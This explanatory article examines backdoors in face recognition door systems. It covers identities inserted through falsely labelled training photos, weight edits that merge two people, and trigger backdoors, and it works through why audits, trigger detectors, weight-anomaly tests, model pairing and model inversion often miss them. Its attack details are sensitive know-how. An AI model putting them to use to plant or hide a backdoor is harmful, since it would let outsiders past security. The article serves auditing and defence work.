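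The experiment also compared faces in an unusual way. The researchers took the part of the network that turns photos into embeddings from an existing model and left it unchanged. They trained only two further layers, which use the differences between two embeddings to determine whether they belong to the same person. The backdoor is in those two layers. Many systems have no trained layers at this point and compute a cosine or a distance instead.

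With a fixed cosine rule, no face can match everyone. Suppose the templates of the 500 employees are at right angles to each other, as the embeddings of different people roughly are. The squares of any new embedding's cosines with these templates add up to at most 1, so an embedding equally similar to all 500 could reach a cosine of only 1/√500, or about 0.045. At a threshold of 0.35, which Chen, Shen and colleagues used for their six networks, an embedding could match at most eight employees. Eight matches need a sum of at least 8 × 0.35², or 0.98, and a ninth would take it above 1. Real templates are not exactly perpendicular, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but a backdoor in the embedding network would still have to target a few particular people.

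### Making two people match

One such person is enough to gain access. Zehavi and colleagues made a network treat two chosen people as one by changing the weights of its last layer after training. Roughly, the photos of each person form a cluster of embeddings, and the edit removes the one direction in which the centres of the two clusters differ, so the clusters end up in the same place. The edit hardly affects comparisons between other people, because the direction that separates the chosen pair has little to do with how other people differ. In a network with embeddings of 512 numbers, the distance between two other people changes by a fraction of a per cent on average.

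In 100 trials, each with two randomly chosen people, the edited network matched 94.82% of the pairs containing one photo of each person. Its accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 99.30%, equivalent to three more errors in a test of 6,000 pairs. The two people did not have to look alike. For Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the success rate was 98.47%. Zehavi and colleagues cite an earlier weight-editing method that succeeded only about 37% of the time in a comparable setting.

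The edit worked less well with a stricter threshold. The researchers repeated the test on a collection chosen so that photos of different people look similar, which requires a lower limit on the distance between embeddings. The success rate fell to 77.48% for one network and 67.52% for another. The merged cluster is wider than an ordinary person's, so some pairs of photos in it no longer pass. A company that sets its threshold using lookalikes gains some protection, although an outsider allowed several attempts would still get in. The success rate might be lower still at a false match rate of one in a million, as used in NIST's evaluations, but the researchers did not test this.

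The edit requires access to the network's weights and photos of both people, but not the training data or the template table. Zehavi and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a public network, edits it and republishes it as an improved version. At the company, a contractor who installs the network could make the outsider match a bribed employee. The table would still contain 500 genuine templates, and the training photos would all have correct labels. The door's log would show the employee's name whenever the outsider came in, so an entry during the employee's holiday could reveal the scheme. The only direct trace would be in the weights, which an auditor can compare with the original file if the supplier has published one.

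### False labels in the network's training data

An attacker who can only alter training data might file the outsider's photos under an employee's name, so that training pulls the two people's embeddings together. This can work only if the supplier trains its network on photos of that employee, which is unlikely with a ready-made network.

Backdoors with a trigger avoid this problem, since the attacker can teach the network to respond to a pattern, but they seem harder to plant in an embedding network than in a classifier. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that methods developed for classifiers with a fixed set of people performed poorly when the network had to compare people it had not seen in training. The resulting networks made so many errors on ordinary photos that probably nobody would use them. The researchers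 had to design a new training penalty to plant a working backdoor, and an attacker who only supplies photos cannot choose the training penalty.

That obstacle can sometimes be overcome. In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in embedding networks trained with a fixed extra margin between people, the usual method today. They also examined complete systems, where one network finds the face in a picture and another computes its embedding. Across 20 such combinations and 15 attacks, they showed that a backdoor in one component can be enough to get past the whole system. An auditor who checks only the embedding network could therefore miss a backdoor in the face detector.

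*Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned training data, with a weaker result than its summary suggests. The researchers trained networks to recognise 51 people by how they typed, read text, browsed pictures and tapped on a phone. Each training example contained two recordings of one user and one of somebody else, and the network learned to treat the first two as similar and the third as different. In some examples, the researchers added an artificial signal to the other person's recording and relabelled it as the user's. A recording with that signal was then meant to pass as the user.

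The networks accepted recordings with the signal in 25% to 48% of attempts, depending on the task and the type of network. But they also accepted 23% to 40% of other people's recordings without the signal. For typing, the signal raised the acceptance rate from 24% to 29% in one type of network and from 27% to 35% in the other. For browsing pictures, recordings with the signal were accepted less often than those without it, at 25% against 32% in one type and 30% against 36% in the other. Most of the attack's apparent success is therefore due to the networks' normal error rate.

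The attack is also fairly easy to notice. The false match rate rose by 5 to 9 percentage points in every comparison, and the networks accepted 3 to 9 points fewer of the legitimate users' own recordings, although the abstract describes performance on clean data as largely preserved. The chance that a genuine recording scores higher than an impostor's, a common measure of accuracy, fell by 5 to 7 points. An operator who knew the system's earlier error rates would have reason to investigate. Lahrech and colleagues call the attack discreet mainly in comparison with attacks that alter recordings after training, which caused larger changes. The trigger was an artificial signal, so the study does not test whether a network can learn to accept a person's natural way of typing as someone else's.

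### What each method requires and leaves behind

The table compares these methods with an inserted identity in a two-class classifier.

| Method | Access needed | Whom the outsider can pass as | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted identity in a two-class classifier | The authorised photo folder, before training | An authorised person, with no particular name | False labels in the folder, if the company keeps it; no readable entry in the model |
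| New template | Permission to enrol people | A newly enrolled person | An entry that is not on the authorised list |
| Template under an employee's name | Administrator rights over the template table | That employee | A template that does not match the employee's face |
| Enrolment with a patch | An employee who enrols without supervision | That employee, for anyone who wears the patch | The patch in the enrolment photo, if the system keeps it |
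| Self-updating template | Repeated access to the camera and a photo of the user | That user | Stored samples that lie far from the user's face, all in a similar direction |
| Master Key | Control of the network's training | Any enrolled person | Hundreds of thousands of false pairs, if the supplier keeps them; altered weights |
| Edit that merges two people | The network's weights, and photos of both people | One chosen person | A last layer that differs from the original |
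| Behavioural trigger | Part of the network's training data | A chosen user, with limited success | Relabelled recordings and higher error rates for everyone |

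## Why do accuracy tests on random people miss the extra person?

An accuracy test measures how often a system errs on a sample of people. A system with an inserted identity wrongly accepts one extra person, and if that person is not in the sample, the test result looks the same as it would for a system without the insertion. Cryptographers have proved stricter limits on what black-box tests can detect, but a random sample can miss one person by chance alone.

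The most convenient test can even count the outsider's admission as a success. Engineers usually measure accuracy on collected photos that they set aside before training. Suppose the company sets aside 4 of the 20 photos in each person's folder. The test then contains 2,000 photos of employees and 4 of the outsider, all labelled "authorised". Admitting the outsider counts as four correct answers, so a system that turned the outsider away would score slightly worse. Auditors therefore need test photos labelled from the authorised list, not from the photo folders.

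### One person in eight billion

If the auditors instead tested the system on strangers drawn at random from all 8 billion people on Earth, the outsider would add 1 in 8 billion to the false match rate.

The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, gives the number of trials needed to rule out a rate this small. If the system wrongly accepts a random stranger with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without an error, the auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), gives the example of 300 trials without an error, which support a rate of 1% or less. To support a rate of 1.25 in 10 billion or less, the auditors would need 24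 billion trials without an error, three times the number of people alive. Even if they never tested anyone twice, they would need to test 7.6 billion people for a 95% chance of including the outsider.

Even 24 billion trials would be enough only if the system never accepted anyone else by mistake. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 without the outsider, the outsider raises it by about one part in 800,000. By the standard's "rule of 30", auditors need 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, which takes 300,000 trials at this rate. For the outsider's contribution to equal two standard errors, auditors would need about 26 million billion trials.

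Commercial tests are much coarser. The test laboratory iBeta offers to report false accept rates down to 0.001% with 95% confidence, and that rate is 80,000 times the outsider's contribution.

Taking more photos of the same strangers doesn't make a test more likely to include the secretly added person. Only the number of people tested matters, so a million photos of 1,000 strangers still give the auditors only 1,000 chances of including that person. ISO/IEC also warns that ten comparisons from each of 100 people give less certainty than one from each of 1,000, because some people cause more errors than others.

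Testers can also estimate a low false match rate from a small sample by extrapolating from its scores to rarer, higher ones, as ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) describes. This assumes that the rare high scores follow the same pattern as the rest. But the outsider's score is high because of 20 false labels, so other strangers' scores can't be used to predict it.

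### Scanning a city

Auditors are more likely to test the outsider if they know roughly where that person lives. Suppose they know it is a city of one million people, and the door's false match rate without tampering is 1 in 10,000. A random panel of 30,000 residents would produce about 3 false matches and have a 3% chance of including the outsider. Even if it did include the outsider, the total would be about 4 instead of 3, and an untampered system would produce 4 or more in about 35% of such tests.

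A scan of the whole city would certainly include the outsider. Excluding employees, it would yield about 100 innocent matches and one planted match. The count again wouldn't show that someone had been added, since the number of innocent matches could easily be 90 or 110. But the scan would narrow the search from a million people to about 101.

Real counts vary more than this calculation suggests, because false matches are not spread evenly. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows NIST results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, the rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. If most of the company's employees have similar backgrounds, residents with the same background will make up a large part of the 100 innocent matches. An investigation that treats every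 match as a suspect would then mainly target people from that group.

### Separating the planted match from the innocent ones

Filtering matches by score is a good first step, because most accidental matches only just pass the threshold, while the outsider scores about as high as an employee. An auditor can raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, as in the earlier example, for the scan only and leave it unchanged at the door. About 10 accidental matches would remain, and the outsider would still have a 98% chance of passing, the same as an employee.

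High scores have already exposed labelling errors in NIST's own tests. In searches of 12 million police photos, some pairs labelled as different people score as high as pairs of the same person. Grother attributes this to twins and siblings, and to people who appear in the collection under two identities.

New photos give auditors further evidence, because an accidental match may depend on one picture's lighting or angle, while the outsider should pass on nearly every good photo. Suppose the outsider passes 95% of the time and an innocent person who matched by accident passes half the time. If the auditors take ten new photos of each, the outsider has a 99% chance of matching on at least eight, and the innocent person has about a 5% chance.

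Some innocent people do match others persistently. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (1998), Doddington, Liggett and colleagues studied this in voice recognition and gave the types of speaker animal names that researchers still use. Sheep are ordinary users, and goats are people the system often fails to recognise. Lambs are easy to imitate, so other people's voices often match theirs. Wolves are good at matching other people. Using up to 399,462 comparisons between different speakers, the team rejected chance as the explanation for goats, lambs and wolves. They thought people probably varied along a continuum rather than falling into separate classes. They also cite an earlier study in which the false alarm rate varied ninefold depending on which speakers happened to be selected.

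If a door keeps accepting a stranger, a plausible innocent explanation is that the stranger is a wolf, someone who easily matches other people's records. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) describes the same problem at borders, where a traveller who is on no watchlist may set off an alert just because their face matches easily. But being a wolf depends on the system as well as the person. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found in tests on iris images that the boundaries between the animal classes were unstable and moved with the system's settings. A person who is a wolf for one network may therefore be an ordinary user, called a sheep, for another.

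This suggests checking with a second model, but the result depends on that model's training data. Suppose the company trains a different network on the same folders, and two photos of one person have a cosine of 0.75 instead of 0.7. In the toy classifier from earlier, each of the outsider's 20 photos then adds exp(−2.5), or 0.082, to the score, for a total of 1.64. That is the same as an employee's score and far above the threshold of 0.5. The second model admits the outsider because it was trained on the same false labels, so its agreement with the first doesn't show that the outsider is authorised.

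Agreement between the two networks is still useful for filtering out accidental matches. If the networks made accidental errors independently, each at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that both would accept any of the 100 innocent people would be about 1%. Real networks share some weaknesses, so both would accept more innocent people than this. A model trained only on photos checked against the authorised list would reject the outsider, but it would also reject most of the accidental matches.

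Lookalikes and twins of employees can pass all of these checks. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* that photos of lookalikes get very high similarity scores. They trained a separate detector to tell lookalikes from genuine matches, with an equal error rate of about 2.7%. It examines the differences between two photos' embeddings, so it needs to know which person to compare the visitor with, and a two-class classifier does not provide that information.

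The auditors can instead check whether a person the system accepts resembles someone on the authorised list. An employee's twin does, and the outsider normally does not. But a missing likeness is not enough to show that somebody planted the match, because a network can confuse a stranger with an employee when a human reviewer sees no likeness. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 177 people with 10 face recognition networks and found that the people and the networks broadly agreed on how similar two photos of the same person were, but disagreed strikingly about photos of different people.

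| Person whom the door accepts | High score | Passes on most new photos | Accepted by a second model trained on the same folders | Resembles an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental match | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Usually not |
| Wolf | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Employee's identical twin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inserted identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

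Someone whom two networks both naturally mistake for many other people (a "wolf") would still look much like an inserted identity. These checks can give the auditors a short list of people to investigate, but they can't prove that anyone on it bribed someone.

### Relatives and lookalikes of the outsider

The inserted photos may also let in people who resemble the outsider. In the toy classifier, 20 photos reach the threshold of 0.5 when each adds 0.025, which happens at a cosine of about 0.63. A sibling with a cosine of 0.65 to the outsider's photos would score 0.60 and get in, while one with a cosine of 0.5 would be rejected.

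NIST's tests on twins give an idea of how similar relatives appear to real networks. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, used 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people of the same sex would pass. For five of the most accurate algorithms, the false match rates on good-quality photos were:

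| Pair | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9–16.2% |

More accurate algorithms were no better at telling twins of the same sex apart. Raising the threshold enough to reject twins would also lock out too many legitimate users. These results come from comparing pairs of photos, and nobody seems to have tested twins on a two-class classifier with an inserted identity. But if the classifier relies on similar features, the outsider's identical twin would almost certainly get in, and a fraternal twin of the same sex probably would too.

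Such side effects hardly improve a random test. If 99 relatives and lookalikes around the world could also get in, they and the extra person would together add 1 in 80 million to the false match rate, and bounding a rate that small would still take 240 million trials. A local scan might benefit more, since relatives often live near each other. Two brothers who both match, although neither resembles an employee, would be worth investigating.

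Averages can hide even a large number of lookalikes. *How Unique Is a Face* (Balazia, Happy and colleagues, 2021) measured how well each person's photos stand apart from everyone else's. The paper notes that replacing half of a collection with twins of the other half would barely change the average, because each person is compared with everybody and has only one twin. It therefore proposes comparing each person only with the most similar other person. On photos of twins, this measure fell almost to its minimum. Auditors can likewise report the highest-scoring strangers in a test as well as the average error rate.

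### How much does a classifier accept?

Samples from random people cover only a small part of the inputs a classifier could receive. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) compares the measured false match rate with the acceptance region, the share of all possible inputs that the classifier accepts. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, with the user's samples all below 0.5 and everyone else's above it. A classifier that accepts everything below 0.5 makes no errors on either group, yet it accepts half of all possible inputs.

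The researchers trained two-class classifiers for individual users on faces, voices, walking patterns and touchscreen swipes. They then gave each classifier a million random lists of numbers in place of embeddings or other measurements. As a remedy, they retrained the classifiers with random noise labelled as "not authorised". These are the average results for faces:

| Type of classifier | False match rate | Random inputs accepted | False match rate after retraining | Random inputs accepted after retraining |
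|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary | 5.0% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Curved boundary (radial) | 4.0% | 1% | 4.0% | 1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 3.0% | 78% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 6.5% | 4% |

The random forest had the lowest false match rate and by far the largest acceptance region. Training penalises a classifier only for errors on its examples, so the classifier can assign the empty space between them to either class without penalty. Results also varied widely between users, which the averages did not show. One voice classifier accepted nearly all random inputs, although its equal error rate was only about 10%.

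An attacker exploiting a large acceptance region (the set of inputs the classifier accepts) normally has to bypass the camera and send numbers or artificial images straight to the classifier. An outsider added to the training list uses the camera like everyone else and needs only a tiny region. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a user's own face samples cover on average about 6 parts in 10⁹⁸ of the space of possible embeddings. By the rule of three, a million random inputs with no acceptances can only show that the acceptance region is smaller than about 3 millionths of the space tested. A test with random inputs could therefore miss every employee as well as the outsider. Retraining with noise probably wouldn't remove the outsider either, because the outsider's photos would still be labelled "authorised".

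### Testing people with a link to the company

A test has a much better chance of finding the extra person if it includes the people most likely to have arranged an insertion. Former staff, contractors, suppliers and associates of the people who handle the photo folders have more contact with the company than a random resident. Suppose there are 2,000 such people, and the auditors estimate a 30% chance that the outsider is one of them. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the test would produce an average of 0.2 innocent matches. If there is an inserted identity, the chance that a given match is that person would be about 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

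A random panel of 2,000 city residents would produce just as many innocent matches but have only a 0.2% chance of including the outsider. A match from that panel would have about a 1% chance of being the outsider. The targeted test's advantage depends entirely on the 30% figure, which is an assumption. If the outsider has no traceable link to the company, the targeted test may be no better than a random one.

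Matches in each group can also have innocent explanations. A former employee may match because the company has not yet retrained the classifier without that person's photos, which is a security problem but not evidence of a bribe. A relative of a current employee may match because the two look alike. Before drawing conclusions, the auditors should check when the classifier was last trained and compare each matched person with the employees.

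Privacy concerns limit such testing. ISO/IEC says that tests should comply with data protection rules, which may require full disclosure, signed consent and strictly anonymous data. It adds that test subjects may need a way to have their samples deleted. Few cities could get a million residents to consent to a scan. To test the friends and relatives of staff, the company would have to find out who they are, which is itself intrusive. Old badge photos of former staff are easier to use, but those people may never have agreed to have their photos used this way.

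Consent also weakens the test, because the outsider can decline to take it. If the auditors must keep the results anonymous, they may learn that the door accepts somebody in the group but not whom. The company can avoid part of this problem by making the test a routine step when someone leaves. It can explain the procedure in the contract, retrain the classifier without the person's photos, take several new pictures at the door on the last day, and delete the new pictures once the system has rejected the person.

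## Can the extra person be found by examining the trained model?

The toy classifier from earlier keeps its training photos, so an auditor who opened it would see all 501 faces it accepts, with 20 photos of each. All 10,020 photos have the label "authorised", so nothing in the classifier distinguishes the outsider from the employees. To pick out the outsider, the auditor needs the authorised list, which the personnel department keeps separately from the model.

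A neural network is much harder to read, but the same limit applies to it. Training depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the photos, so the same data can produce many different models. Let T(A, R) be the probability distribution of models produced by training on the authorised photos A and the random set R. In the company with the bribed employee, A contains photos of 500 employees and the outsider. Suppose a second company uses the same procedure and the same photos, but employs all 501 people. Both companies' models are random draws from T(A, R), so a test that uses only the model must flag them with the same probability. If it catches 95% of the tampered models, it also wrongly flags 95% of the models from honest companies of this kind.

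This holds for both white-box tests, which use a model's internal numbers, and black-box tests, which use only its answers. It does not rely on cryptography, unlike the stronger limits researchers have proved for backdoors designed to stay hidden.

### How far the argument goes

The argument assumes that the outsider's photos could have come from an ordinary employee. Suppose every employee was photographed with the same office camera, while the outsider's photos came from a phone. The model might treat the outsider's face slightly differently, and a sensitive test could detect this. But the test would give the same result for an employee who was hired remotely and sent in phone photos, so the auditor would have to know how many employees have such photos before drawing any conclusion.

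A similar clue could appear if the random set also contains photos of the outsider. A company that employs the outsider should remove those photos, but a bribed employee may not know they are there. The network then learns from contradictory labels for one face. An honest company would produce the same contradiction if its random set included photos of an employee and it never checked for them.

If the auditor could somehow count the people in the weights, knowing that the company has 500 employees might also help. But a headcount is already information about the authorised list, and a common innocent reason for a count of 501 is that an employee left after the model was last trained.

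The argument applies only to models produced by the normal training procedure. Someone who plants a trigger pattern, or edits the weights after training, produces a model that an honest company would be very unlikely to produce. Most published detectors look for signs of such tampering.

The audit is easier if the auditor has the authorised list and photos of the people on it. The auditor can then train a reference model on data known to be correct and check whether the suspect model behaves differently. The two models should differ clearly on the outsider's face, but the auditor still has to find that face without knowing whose it is.

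### Looking for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector from the University of Chicago, checks a classifier for backdoors. According to the university's *Computer scientists design way to close ‘backdoors’ in AI-based security systems*, it calculates how many pixels must change to move many different pictures from one label to another. That number is suspiciously low if a planted trigger, such as an earring, makes the classifier give the same label to anyone who wears it.

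*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested Neural Cleanse on eight networks whose triggers spread over the whole face. Each network recognised ten people. Four networks responded to a natural expression, such as a smile or arched eyebrows, and four to a photo-app filter, such as one that makes a face look older. The filters changed between 78% and 88% of the image. For each label, Neural Cleanse computed the smallest patch that would make the network assign that label to other people's photos, then reported the label whose patch was unusually small. It named the right label for one network out of eight, which is no better than chance, since random guessing among ten labels would be right for 0.8 networks on average.

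This method is even less suited to finding an inserted identity, because no single feature gets everyone admitted. In the toy classifier, a stranger is admitted once their cosine similarity to one person's 20 photos reaches about 0.63. This holds for the outsider's photos and every employee's, so the smallest change that admits a stranger is no more likely to lead to the outsider than to anyone else. A two-class classifier also gives only two patch sizes to compare, and neither can stand out because two numbers are always equally far from their median.

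STRIP, another detector that Sarkar and colleagues tested, checks each photo as it arrives. It blends the photo with each of 100 others and records the network's predictions. With an ordinary photo, the other faces interfere and the predictions vary. A strong trigger keeps producing the same prediction despite the blending. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy, −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ, where aᵢ is the network's output for person i, and flags photos whose entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary photos, STRIP detected none of the photos with filters and between 0% and 30% of those with expressions, or at most three of the ten test photos for each expression.

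Blending a photo with an unrelated face would affect the outsider and an employee in the same way. If the blend's embedding is halfway between those of the two faces, either person's score in the toy classifier would fall from 0.996 to about 0.13. A rule that used this drop to flag the outsider would therefore also lock out employees.

Some newer filters check photos for visible additions. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) have five vision-language models, programs that can answer questions about images, vote on whether a photo contains a trigger such as make-up or a sticker. They report that the system found and corrected all the poisoned images in tests on three photo collections. If an outsider arrives with an unaltered face, there is no such addition to find.

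### Searching for worn objects

In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) came closer to what an investigator would need, because they tried to identify the object that triggers a backdoor. They trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger, such as sunglasses, a hat or a fake moustache. Their search first used 200 clean photos to compute a pattern that pushed other people's pictures into the target label, with penalties that kept the pattern small and smooth. The pattern did not have to resemble a real object. The search then compared this pattern with pictures of 50 accessories, found the best position and size for each, pasted them onto faces, and ranked them by how often they fooled the network.

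The search that first computed a pattern placed the right type and colour of object among its top five for 74% of the networks. A brute-force search, which pastes every object in many places without computing a pattern, did so for 56%. With 101 irrelevant objects added to the collection, the success rates were 68% and 38%, so the computed pattern helped more as the number of candidates grew. For triggers that combined two objects, the success rates were 20% and 0%.

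The method was less reliable at detecting whether a network had a backdoor. In a test with ten clean and ten tampered networks, the threshold that caught nearly all the tampered ones also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute these false alarms to accidental weaknesses that make a clean network misidentify people who wear a certain object.

This search works because people wear only a limited range of things on their faces, and investigators can collect pictures of those things. To find an inserted identity, they would have to collect pictures of people instead. Trying them all would repeat the scan of strangers described earlier and produce the same matches to innocent people. The first step might still be useful if it produced a recognisable face, which is the aim of model inversion, discussed below.

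### Looking for changes in the weights

FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, has about 24 million weights, and training it twice on the same photos produces different values for them. A detector that examines the weights therefore has to tell changes caused by tampering from random variation between training runs.

In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) measured how clean networks vary by chance so that they could recognise tampered ones. They trained 30 clean networks on photos of 10,575 people, and 22 tampered networks that mistook one chosen person for another when a pattern, such as a flower or a small white square, appeared in the picture. From 18 of the clean networks, they took the weights of one late layer, a table of 512 by 1,792 numbers. They compressed each column of 512 numbers to 76 and fitted a statistical model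 of how the columns usually vary. A network counted as tampered if its columns were very improbable under this model. A suitable threshold would have perfectly separated the other 12 clean networks from the 22 tampered ones.

The test conditions favoured the detector. All the networks were made by retraining only the last two layers of the same pretrained network, so any trace of the backdoor had to be in those layers. The training procedure also gave extra importance to the two people involved in each backdoor, which may have made the trace larger. The test included only 12 clean networks, so even a result with no false alarms is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to 22%.

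The detector did much worse in a harder test. In *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) used the now common training method with a fixed margin between people and also retrained an earlier layer. The test included 193 clean networks and 18 tampered ones. Given one of each, the detector ranked the tampered network as more suspicious in 45% to 78% of cases, depending on the layer it examined; chance would give 50%. Unnervik suspects that the trace spreads through the network when training can change more layers. If so, tampering would be even harder to detect in a door classifier that the company trains from start to finish.

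The triggers in these tampered networks were all added patterns, so the results don't show whether the method can find a natural face. The indistinguishability argument doesn't rule this out, because the clean networks are trained on the correct list, which gives the auditor the independent knowledge needed. But adding a genuine employee changes the data in the same way as adding an outsider, so the detector might react to a new employee unless the auditor reproduces the exact list from the day of training.

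An auditor who can do that could more simply train a reference model on the clean data and install it at the door, which takes one training run instead of 18. Comparing weights would then only help to establish whether somebody had tampered with the old model, and it would not identify the extra person.

Unnervik and Marcel also mention detectors trained on many clean and tampered networks. These can work for triggers, which make a network behave in a way that normal training does not. They would fail for inserted identities if the example networks came from companies with different staff, because every tampered network could equally be a clean one from a company with one more employee.

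### A test for edited weights

One white-box test can check for the edit that Zehavi and colleagues used to merge two people in a template system. The edit removes a direction from the embeddings, which leaves a trace in the last layer's weight matrix, so the test needs no photos or other networks.

For example, suppose a table has two rows, (2, 1) and (0, 1). An edit that removes the difference between the two outputs replaces both rows with their average, (1, 1). This reduces the table's rank, which is its number of independent rows, from two to one. Ordinary training is noisy enough that a layer with 512 rows almost always has the full rank of 512, so a rank of 511 is a strong sign of an edit. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version of the edit that evades this test.

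The rank test can't detect an inserted identity in a classifier, because the outsider's photos go through the same noisy training as everyone else's and the table keeps its full rank.

### Comparing two models at the door

Unnervik and colleagues proposed detecting the trigger when the attacker uses it, instead of searching for it beforehand. Their system, called model pairing, sends every photo through two face networks from different sources and raises an alarm if their results disagree.

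Two networks represent the same face with different numbers, so the system first translates one network's embedding e into the other's format by computing We + c, where W is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. The researchers chose W and c to make the translated embeddings of ordinary photos as similar as possible to the second network's embeddings of the same photos. About 13,000 photos without names were enough, and the calculation took seconds. At the door, the system computes the cosine between the translated embedding and the second network's embedding, and raises an alarm if the cosine is below a threshold.

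The researchers tested ten combinations of networks and triggers in which at least one network had a backdoor. They chose the threshold based on the share of ordinary photos it would wrongly flag. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms that share would produce at a door that 500 employees each use once a day.

| Ordinary photos flagged | Trigger photos missed, average | Trigger photos missed, worst combination | False alarms per day |
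|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% | 91% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 22% | 49% | 5 |
| 5% | 4% | 13% | 25 |

A guard could probably look into five alarms a day, and the system would then catch most uses of the backdoor. But the attacker needs only one undetected entry, and at this 5% setting has a 22% chance of getting it on the first attempt. Even when both networks were clean, the system at this setting flagged 13% to 31% of the photos with a trigger pattern, so an alarm about somebody with an odd accessory would be weak evidence of a backdoor. An alarm also doesn't show which of the two networks has the backdoor. Unnervik points out that the method can never show that a network is clean, since it responds only when someone uses the backdoor.

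Unlike the trigger detectors, pairing makes no assumption about what sets off the backdoor, so in principle it can work for natural faces. Consider the edit that merges the outsider with an employee. If two photos of one person have a cosine of 0.7 and different people's embeddings are at right angles, the component shared by the outsider's photos accounts for 70% of each embedding's squared length. The edit removes half of this, or 35% of the total, which leaves a cosine of √0.65, or 0.81, with the unedited embedding. For a random stranger, the edit removes only about 1 part in 512 of the squared length, and the cosine stays above 0.99. Comparison with a clean second network would therefore show a noticeable difference for the outsider and an equal one for the employee. Two real networks also differ somewhat on ordinary faces, so it is unclear whether 0.81 would be low enough to raise an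 alarm.

To check its two-class classifier against a second model, the company would compare the models' scores instead of embeddings. The source of the labels would matter more than the source of the network, because a second model trained on the same folders would also admit the outsider. The second model therefore has to learn from photos that someone else collected and checked against the authorised list. The two would then disagree when the outsider came to the door, and the camera would have a picture of that person. If each classifier wrongly rejected 0.5% of employees' attempts, independently of the other, they would also disagree on about five employees a day, whom the guard could check by name. The company could also open the door only when both classifiers agree to admit someone, which would keep the outsider out even if nobody read the log.

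### Reconstructing the faces a model accepts

Model inversion is an attempt to compute pictures of the people in the training data from the model itself, so it does not require the outsider to appear. Matthew Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart described an early version in 2015, which used the confidence values that a model outputs with its answers. Researchers study the method mainly as a threat to privacy, but an auditor could use it to see whom a classifier has learned to admit.

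Current versions rely on a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers w into a realistic face G(w). Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general formula. To reconstruct person y from a model that computes the probability P(y | x) for a photo x, the program searches for the w that minimises

−log P(y | G(w)) + λ × L(w).

The first term is small when the model scores the face as a strong match for y. The second term, L(w), is small when the face looks like a natural photo, and the number λ sets this term's importance. Without the second term, the search could end at a meaningless pattern that the model also scores as a strong match.

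The search often ends at the wrong face even so. Studies of model inversion usually measure success with a second classifier, trained on the same private photos, and count a reconstruction as correct if that classifier recognises the person. Ho and colleagues retested 27 set-ups by asking a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 2.0, whether the reconstruction showed the same person as four real photos. On real photos, Gemini recognised 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4% of the others. Four of the results were:

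| Attack | Source of the generator's training images | Success according to the second classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA | Same photo collection as the target model | 90% | 80% |
| PLGMI | Same photo collection as the target model | 99% | 74% |
| PPA | Photos from the website Flickr | 91% | 28% |
| IFGMI | Portraits in works of art | 73% | 2% |

The 80% in the first row was the best result. The 2% in the last row is below Gemini's own error rate, so that attack may not have worked. Most of the failures were faces that the model accepts with high confidence although they do not look like the person. Other models trained on the same photos make the same mistakes. In three tests, a second classifier accepted 74% to 98% of these false faces, but less than 1% of ordinary photos of other people.

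In these experiments, each class in a face classifier stood for one person, and the researchers chose whose face to reconstruct. The company's classifier has a single class for all 501 people. In the toy version, the score has a peak at the centre of each person's cluster of photos, and all 501 peaks are equally high. If every search ended at a random peak, the auditor would need about 1,500 searches for a 95% chance of reaching the outsider's peak, and about 3,400 to find them all. A computer could feasibly run that many. The auditor could also shorten the work by penalising faces that resemble an employee.

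The auditor would then compare the reconstructions with photos of the people on the authorised list and look for a face that matches nobody. At the best success rate, 80%, about 100 of the 500 employees' reconstructions would also match nobody. At 28%, about 360 would. The outsider's picture would be among them, and it might not be recognisable.

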